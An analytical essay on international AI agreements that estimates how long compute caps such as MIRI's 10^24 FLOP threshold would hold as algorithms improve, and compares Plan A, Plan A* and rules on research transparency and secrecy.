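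Their evidence from real models is mixed. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came very close to the best at any price. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a very rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The price comparison applies to people who use models that someone else has trained. The parameter comparison, which shows no sign of convergence, is closer to the situation of a hidden program that trains its own.

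The best reply to the paper comes from Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the paper. They proved that whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure has an upper limit. The same skill can often be measured with or without a limit. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If a cap keeps the frontier's compute at 100 times the hidden program's, the frontier's models make about half as many mistakes as the program's. When the program's models fail 20 percent of the time, the frontier's fail 10 percent of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. Once better methods have cut the program's failure rate to 2 percent, the gap is one point, but the frontier's models still fail half as often.

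Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so she will eventually find that cheap models do as well as expensive ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task she can, and will always prefer the larger model.

Governments would have to decide whether a capability's danger depends on how reliably it works or on how it compares with a rival's. If a capability does most of its harm once it works reliably, a system that fails 2 percent of the time is about as dangerous as one that fails 1 percent of the time, and the frontier's lead gives no protection. In a contest between attackers and defenders, a lasting twofold difference in failure rates could decide who wins. *Meek Models* makes an exception for contests, because opponents look for the situations that a rival handles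 badly. It also leaves open whether its model applies to AI that learns from its own attempts or from artificial data, since such AI is no longer limited to imitating human text. That uncertainty is important because much recent progress has come from this kind of training.

### How long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the treaty's 10^24 FLOP cap. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can know what a model can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, either. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, and so it chose a low number. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of early 2025, took four times as much compute.

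Below the cap, the draft would require developers to get approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check that the run used only methods from an approved list. Anyone could keep using older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated these thresholds in May, six months after the draft. If efficiency had grown threefold to 10-fold a year, a run at the cap could by then match one that used 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute with the methods of six months earlier.

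If a capability takes D FLOP with today's methods, and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the capability fits under a cap of K FLOP after

T = ln(D / K) / ln a

years. For D = 5 × 10^26 and K = 10^24, D is 500 times K, so the cap lasts 5.7 years at a = 3.

A similar calculation applies to the draft's limit on unmonitored chips, which is 16 H100-equivalents. At 50 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them about 1,981 years. Efficiency would have to improve by that same factor before they could do the equivalent in one year. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the same calculation can be done for a single home computer.

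| Limit | Years until it allows the equivalent of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, at a = 1.9 | At a = 3 | At a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 10^25 FLOP | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| A cap of 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Runs of 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval | 16.9 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| One year on 16 H100s | 11.8 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| One year on a home computer | 18 to 20 | 10 to 12 | 5.0 to 5.5 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a compute cap. One uses the 10^24 cap, one uses 10^25, and two use 10^27, which is already twice the largest known run. Lowering a cap tenfold makes it last only 2.1 years longer at a = 3 and one year longer at a = 10.

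The table doesn't predict when the treaty would fail. MIRI believes that today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the sense that matters to it, so training one under the cap would not be a disaster. If the dangerous capability would take 100 times as much compute as these models, the cap would last another 4.2 years at a = 3 or two years at a = 10. But methods are already improving, before any agreement exists. The drafters imagined their treaty taking effect one to two years after they wrote. At a = 10, two years of negotiation would use up most of the cap's 2.7 years.

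MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, assuming they train with 8-bit numbers. That doubles their speed and brings the dates for 16 H100s forward by about seven and a half months at a = 3. Memory limits could push the dates back, since 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes between them and a home computer has far less. A model might need few enough FLOP to train and still not fit in memory. The table also does not account for further training of older models, which could make the cap ineffective sooner because those models have already been trained with more compute than the cap would allow.

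Progress may not be steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for language models 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. They worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, which would weaken a treaty slowly enough to give plenty of warning.

### Would a lasting pause need ever stricter enforcement?

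Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research did, and others become indefinite bans. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) makes this distinction and argues that an indefinite pause on AI would be substantially worse than a brief one, and probably harmful on balance. A common objection to a long pause is that enforcement would have to get stricter every year to have the same effect.

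Scher and colleagues, who want a long halt, accept much of this. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest group of chips that inspectors need to watch. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after the second, and a fifth of an H100, roughly one home computer, after the fourth. If requirements fell tenfold a year, the limit would reach that level in about two years. They don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

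These dates are much earlier than those in the table because they are based on a stricter aim, keeping exactly as much protection as on the first day. The table's dates mark when a small computer could match a frontier run. The draft's limit starts so low that inspectors need not tighten it for some years. But the starting limit of 16 H100s is already difficult to enforce, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor it reliably.

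Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten draws a different conclusion from the same trend. He thinks agreements between distrustful rivals become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Governments could slow this trend with modest measures, but to stop it they might need measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of economic growth. He therefore thinks they should finish whatever they want to do under an agreement within a few decades. This is a good argument for planning how to end a pause, but a weaker argument against starting one, since even a decade could be valuable.

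Forethought offers the best answer to the objection. The argument for tightening depends on people with small computers benefiting from new methods as much as everyone else does. If most gains depend on scale, they benefit less, and a hard cap holds back progress better than the threefold figure implies. Forethought applies this to the draft treaty and concludes that there would be less need to ban research. Its figures for a developer who stays at 10^18 FLOP imply progress of about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the 10^24 cap would last 9.7 years instead of 5.7.

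This rate is probably too slow for anyone the cap would affect. The cap is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, which even a home computer can perform in a few hours. An intermediate case seems more plausible. If half of a 10-fold yearly improvement came from methods that only help above the cap, requirements below it would fall 3.2-fold a year, and the cap would last 5.4 years instead of 2.7. Enforcement would still have to tighten, but about half as fast.

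Scale dependence is less reassuring about a large hidden program. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would be training far above the cap, where it could use methods that don't help developers under the cap. It would have to discover those methods itself, because no legal developer would be working at that scale. The cap would therefore slow small groups for longer than critics of a pause expect, but it would slow a state with a large hidden stock of chips only by depriving it of ideas to copy.

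### Is there a floor?

Compute requirements can't keep falling at these rates forever. If they fell tenfold a year, a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take a single operation after 27 years. Progress must slow down before then, and if it stops while the requirement is still high, enforcement can stop tightening too.

The human brain is the usual guide to where a floor might be. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain would have done about 10^24 FLOP, with a range from 10^22 to 10^26. The middle of this range happens to be the draft treaty's cap, and developers need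 no approval below the bottom of the range.

Where the floor lies in this range matters a great deal. If no method could ever train a dangerous AI with less than 10^24 FLOP, a home computer running at half its peak speed would need 200 to 600 years to train one, and governments would never have to police people's homes. Sixteen H100s would need about four years, so the draft's chip limit would be roughly right permanently. If the floor were 10^22 FLOP, the home computer would need only two to six years.

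The brain is an unreliable guide to how much compute machines need, however. Evolution had to work with slow cells, little energy and a skull small enough for childbirth. Engineers have none of these constraints, so machines might need less compute. Some narrow capabilities certainly do. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, and they think similar tools could one day help someone design a biological weapon.

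The estimate could also be too low, because a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long search by evolution. Ajeya Cotra, also writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, put evolution's computation at about 10^41 FLOP. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much of the result a child can inherit, but that information may still be difficult to find.

Steven Byrnes thinks that far more efficient designs exist and that someone will find one. He sees little recent progress in the core algorithms of language models, but he argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain would need remarkably little compute. A small group could then build a superintelligence on modest hardware with almost no warning. Scher and colleagues share part of this worry. They take people's ability to learn from much less data than AI models need as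 a sign that much better algorithms are possible, and they admit that their treaty would not hold up if a different approach to AI succeeded.

Learning from little data may still take a lot of compute, though. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while leading models train on more than ten trillion tokens. If the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, it uses about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^11 per token in training, thousands of times less. The comparison is loose because the brain is also seeing, moving and feeling, but people might need so little data because they do so much computation on it. No one has yet built the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, and his argument shows that a jump is possible but gives little indication of when it would happen.

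If he is right, the lifetimes in the table hardly matter, because the cap would fail on the day someone found the new design. MIRI describes its threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The brain is a reason to think 10^24 FLOP might be enough with methods not yet invented.

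## Could rules on compute or research preserve the lag?

A fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the designers of long agreements also look for ways to slow algorithmic progress. If they cut that progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a hidden program with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would be 11.4 years behind instead of 4.2. But a law on research affects a hidden program mainly through the ideas the program copies from others. People who want an agreement also disagree about whether governments should restrain chips, algorithms or both.

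### What slower algorithms would buy

When a cap holds the frontier's compute steady and new methods reach the hidden program at once, the lag is ln R / ln a. For a compute ratio of 100, that gives

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

ln 100 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.4 years

Inspectors would struggle to produce the same lag by finding more chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lag of 11.4 years requires a compute ratio of about 260,000, so inspectors would have to reduce a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 40.

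The gain is only in time, because the frontier still has just 100 times the program's effective compute.

The calculation also assumes that the hidden program slows down along with everyone else. Suppose instead that it copies the open field's 1.5-fold yearly progress and adds 1.2-fold from its own research, for 1.8-fold in total. It would then reach the frontier's starting level after 7.8 years. Because it would be improving faster than open developers, it would overtake them after about 25 years.

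### MIRI's agreement restrains both inputs

Scher and colleagues would limit both compute and research, because they expect developers to make up for a limit on one with progress in the other. Their draft would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict those above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.

Before a run of this size, a developer would submit all its training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. U.S. and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher explains that the list would start with all the major methods already known, and that software could probably check the code against it. If the code used a method not on the list, that would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The check would also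 stop a hidden program from using monitored chips to test whether a new idea works at larger scale.

The list would constrain small groups much more than a large hidden program. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, while 100,000 H100-equivalents need less than two minutes. A program with that many chips could run its own tests, so the list would slow it mainly by slowing the legal researchers it copies.

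The drafters also expect to revise the thresholds. They think some progress would continue despite a ban on research, so the treaty's technical body would test newly trained models to see what developers can now do with a given amount of compute. Its head could lower a threshold immediately if waiting were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

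To hold the best new legal models at the same capability, the cap would have to fall as fast as compute requirements do. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years. The largest legal training run would then be one that 16 H100s can finish in a week. At 1.5-fold progress a year, the cap would take 11.4 years to fall that far. (These times match the lags above because the two thresholds also differ by a factor of 100.) Two rival governments would have to agree to each reduction, and a government with a hidden program might be glad to see legal developers held back.

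Lower thresholds would therefore stop legal developers from reaching dangerous capabilities with better methods, but they wouldn't make a hidden program lag any further behind. Because the hidden program ignores the thresholds, each reduction makes it easier for the program to overtake the developers who comply.

Slowing the hidden program itself requires limits on research. The draft agreement would restrict work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. Governments that signed could not fund, host or publish prohibited research. Inspectors might check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher admits that his team doesn't yet have a good definition of restricted research.

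He is still cautiously optimistic, because few people have the necessary skills. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. From this, he guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate without the top 500 researchers. If so, the lag would triple, from 4.2 years to 12.6 at a = 3 and from two years to six at a = 10. These estimates would be too optimistic if some of the 500 worked for the hidden program.

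The guess also assumes that people do the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI, so they were content to let people keep using them. That view looks out of date now that METR estimates Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. Inspectors would have to know what work models were doing as well as what developers were training. The drafters consider this much harder to verify and warn that it gets harder the longer governments wait.

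### Plan A adds chips and holds back algorithms

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to compute. According to Forethought, the largest training runs would grow about 4.6-fold a year, from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^32 in 2035, while governments slowed algorithmic progress. Most new capability would then come from chips, which a hidden program can't copy. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 16,000 years to perform 10^32 FLOP.

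At that pace, the frontier's compute grows 100-fold in three years. If the frontier started with 100 times the hidden program's compute and algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the hidden program would take 22.7 years to match what the frontier reached in year three. The 1.5 is an illustration, since it's unclear how much the plan would slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought doubts that governments could hold algorithms back while compute grew so much, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods harder to miss. If a method only broke even at 10^26 FLOP, but its advantage then grew as steeply as the Transformer's did, it would cut the compute needed by 100-fold or more at 10^32 FLOP, which even a careless researcher would notice.

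This is a strong objection to the idea that governments could control the pace of open development, but a weaker one to the idea that the lag would last. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. At that scale, the same method would reduce the compute needed only about threefold, so the program could read all about the discovery and still gain little from it.

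Tom Davidson is more worried about how those chips could be used if the deal failed. In his essay for Forethought, he writes that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as it had in 2030, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040, it could take less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

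Plan A's safeguard is to put each country's data centers where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that a government would actually destroy them. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

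Davidson's warning deserves a lot of weight, because a 20-year lag helps little if the deal lasts only ten years, and the plan's own team thinks the deal is more likely to fail than a hidden program is to succeed. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender citing the team's modelling puts the chance that a hidden program matches top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by then at about 50 percent.

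How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson grants that if an uncontrolled race were almost certain to end in extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent, the extra chips could raise it considerably.

### Plan A* restricts the chips instead

Davidson leans towards banning new chips and chip factories first, and letting capabilities grow slowly through software. If better algorithms turned out to be too dangerous, governments could still switch to adding chips. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying data centers that people had come to depend on.

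The main drawback is that software leaks out, which would shorten the lag. To limit this, Davidson suggests improving security, favoring methods that only work with a lot of compute, and designing software to run badly on the kinds of chips a hidden program would have. He isn't sure which order is safer overall, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be easier to control than small ones that don't.

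A staff member of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, proposed a similar plan called Plan A* in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario. The commenter had worked on the scenario for many months. Under Plan A*, governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic progress continue, expecting the chip shortage to slow it substantially. The commenter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans competitive with Plan A.

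The forecast came without a calculation, but we can estimate roughly what it requires. In the Plan A scenario, governments act about a year before superintelligence would have arrived. Suppose effective compute would have grown 15-fold in that year, fivefold from chips and threefold from algorithms. With no new chips and algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year, open developers would reach superintelligence in 6.7 years. For it to take them 15 years, the shortage would have to slow algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year.

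Such a sharp slowdown would be surprising, because Peter Barnett found that many past innovations needed few chips. The forecast is more plausible for an early agreement. If governments acted three years before superintelligence instead of one, the same 1.5-fold progress would give them 20 years. Help from AI researchers would shorten all of these times.

The next table compares how the three proposals would affect a hidden program that starts with a hundredth of the frontier's compute and gets every new method immediately. It uses Scher's guess of a third of the usual progress for MIRI's agreement and 1.5-fold for the other two.

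| Proposal | Monitored training compute | Algorithms | Time for the hidden program to match the starting frontier | Lag for what the frontier reaches in year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Capped at 10^24 FLOP | Governments ban most new research | 12.6 years | No open developer advances the frontier |
| Plan A | Grows 4.6-fold a year | Regulators slow them | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
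| Plan A* | Stays roughly constant | A shortage of chips slows them | 11.4 years | 11.4 years |

If a capability already exists when the agreement begins, the time a hidden program would need to reach it depends only on the rate of algorithmic progress and is almost the same under all three proposals. The proposals differ much more in what the rest of the world would have by then. Under Plan A, it would have monitored systems with vastly more compute behind them, while under MIRI's agreement it would have models from before the agreement, already more than a decade old.

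Plan A therefore does the most to preserve a lead, as long as the deal holds. If the deal collapsed, the other two would leave less compute for anyone to misuse.

### Should the research be public?

Plan A would let anyone read almost all AI research, including code, experiments and training runs, but not model parameters. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an outside commentary, calls this the main way the plan's regulators would decide what to regulate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, ranked it second among the plan's principles, after buying time, in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

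The main argument for openness is that outsiders could judge whether an AI system was safe. Now, the experts with the latest information mostly work for the companies that officials would be regulating. Openness would also remove much of the reason to race for better algorithms, because every rival would get them immediately. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that hidden programs would get the algorithms too, and it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than hidden programs.

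They compare this with two more secretive arrangements and guess what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each, while noting that they aren't security experts. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside secure sites and only approved reports come out, but people can still leave with ideas in their heads. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live at the site and can't leave or send information out.

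If those shares apply on a logarithmic scale, and the hidden program does no research of its own, a program with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would match the frontier's starting level after these times:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Threefold progress a year | 1.5-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8.9 years | 24 years |
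| Algorithmic security | 14% | 30 years | 81 years |

Slowing algorithmic progress helps more than moving from total to filtered transparency. This supports the authors' view that the best protection against leaks is to avoid discovering dangerous algorithms. Keeping algorithms secure would help even more if anyone could do it, but the authors think protecting them from a determined state is incredibly difficult.

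The benefit of secrecy also shrinks if the hidden program can do research. If its own research yields 1.2-fold progress a year, the times in the last column fall to 10, 12 and 19 years. The choice between total and filtered transparency then changes the time by only about two years. Giving up those two years seems reasonable to let outsiders check the safety of the most powerful systems.

The case for openness is much weaker when a single discovery would let a hidden program get by with a small stock of chips. In one part of the scenario, the AI Futures Project imagines a company on the verge of AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. People around the world notice and publicly debate whether to allow it, though it would be "a huge gift" to any hidden programs. A ban could stop legal companies from using the method, but hidden programs that had already learned of it could still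 use it.

One critic in the discussion of the scenario would go much further and restrict what researchers can tell each other. Only people with security clearances would have access to advanced research. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and their American counterparts in Chinese ones. The critic argues that the free sharing of ideas, such as Google's publication of the Transformer, drives most technical progress, so stopping it would slow everyone.

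Another participant asked how such a deal could stay stable if the two governments shared an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence, since each could run it in secret. The critic replied that this would still be better than everyone having the method, but expected it to end in human extinction within a few years. On this view, secrecy helps mainly by delaying the discovery.

The question about stability applies to publication as well as to shared secrecy. If the method is published, both governments can still use it in secret, and so can many others. Shared secrecy keeps the method from groups that have chips but couldn't have found it themselves. But it also excludes the many outsiders who could otherwise search the records of monitored data centers for signs of cheating. Those outsiders would make declared chips harder to misuse, though they couldn't see what happened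 on undeclared ones.

### The cost to speech and science

Rules on AI chips affect few people directly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that AI chips are very different from those in phones and laptops, and that combining many small chips works badly. The largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier run. Ordinary devices could stay unregulated for now, although that would become harder to justify if compute requirements kept falling.

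Rules about research are more intrusive because they limit what people may study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would exempt work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and they hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. That seems optimistic, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may well work for any model. Regulators would therefore have to either forbid some useful science or let some dangerous methods through.

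The United States has restricted knowledge before, and the drafters cite several examples. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. The government also used arms-export rules to hold back the private use of cryptography until 1996. Cryptography now protects everyday payments and messages, so the example shows that such rules are feasible but can delay useful technology.

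A research ban could hurt safety too. In the discussion of the scenario, one of its authors told the critic that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI. He was open to stricter limits if there were enough political support and some way to reduce that harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the broader concern that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development. Whoever decides which research is too dangerous also decides who may do it, and could use that authority against rivals.

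Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, since a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a serious reply, but its strength depends on how likely that outcome is. A research ban would have drawbacks from the first day, while its benefit would depend on how much a hidden program relied on other people's ideas.

Governments could reduce the drawbacks by starting with narrower measures. The drafters suggest first restricting the funding and publication of dangerous research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also point to a centre set up in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to move to other subjects would restrict speech much less than punishing them for publishing, and would make them less likely to join a hidden program.
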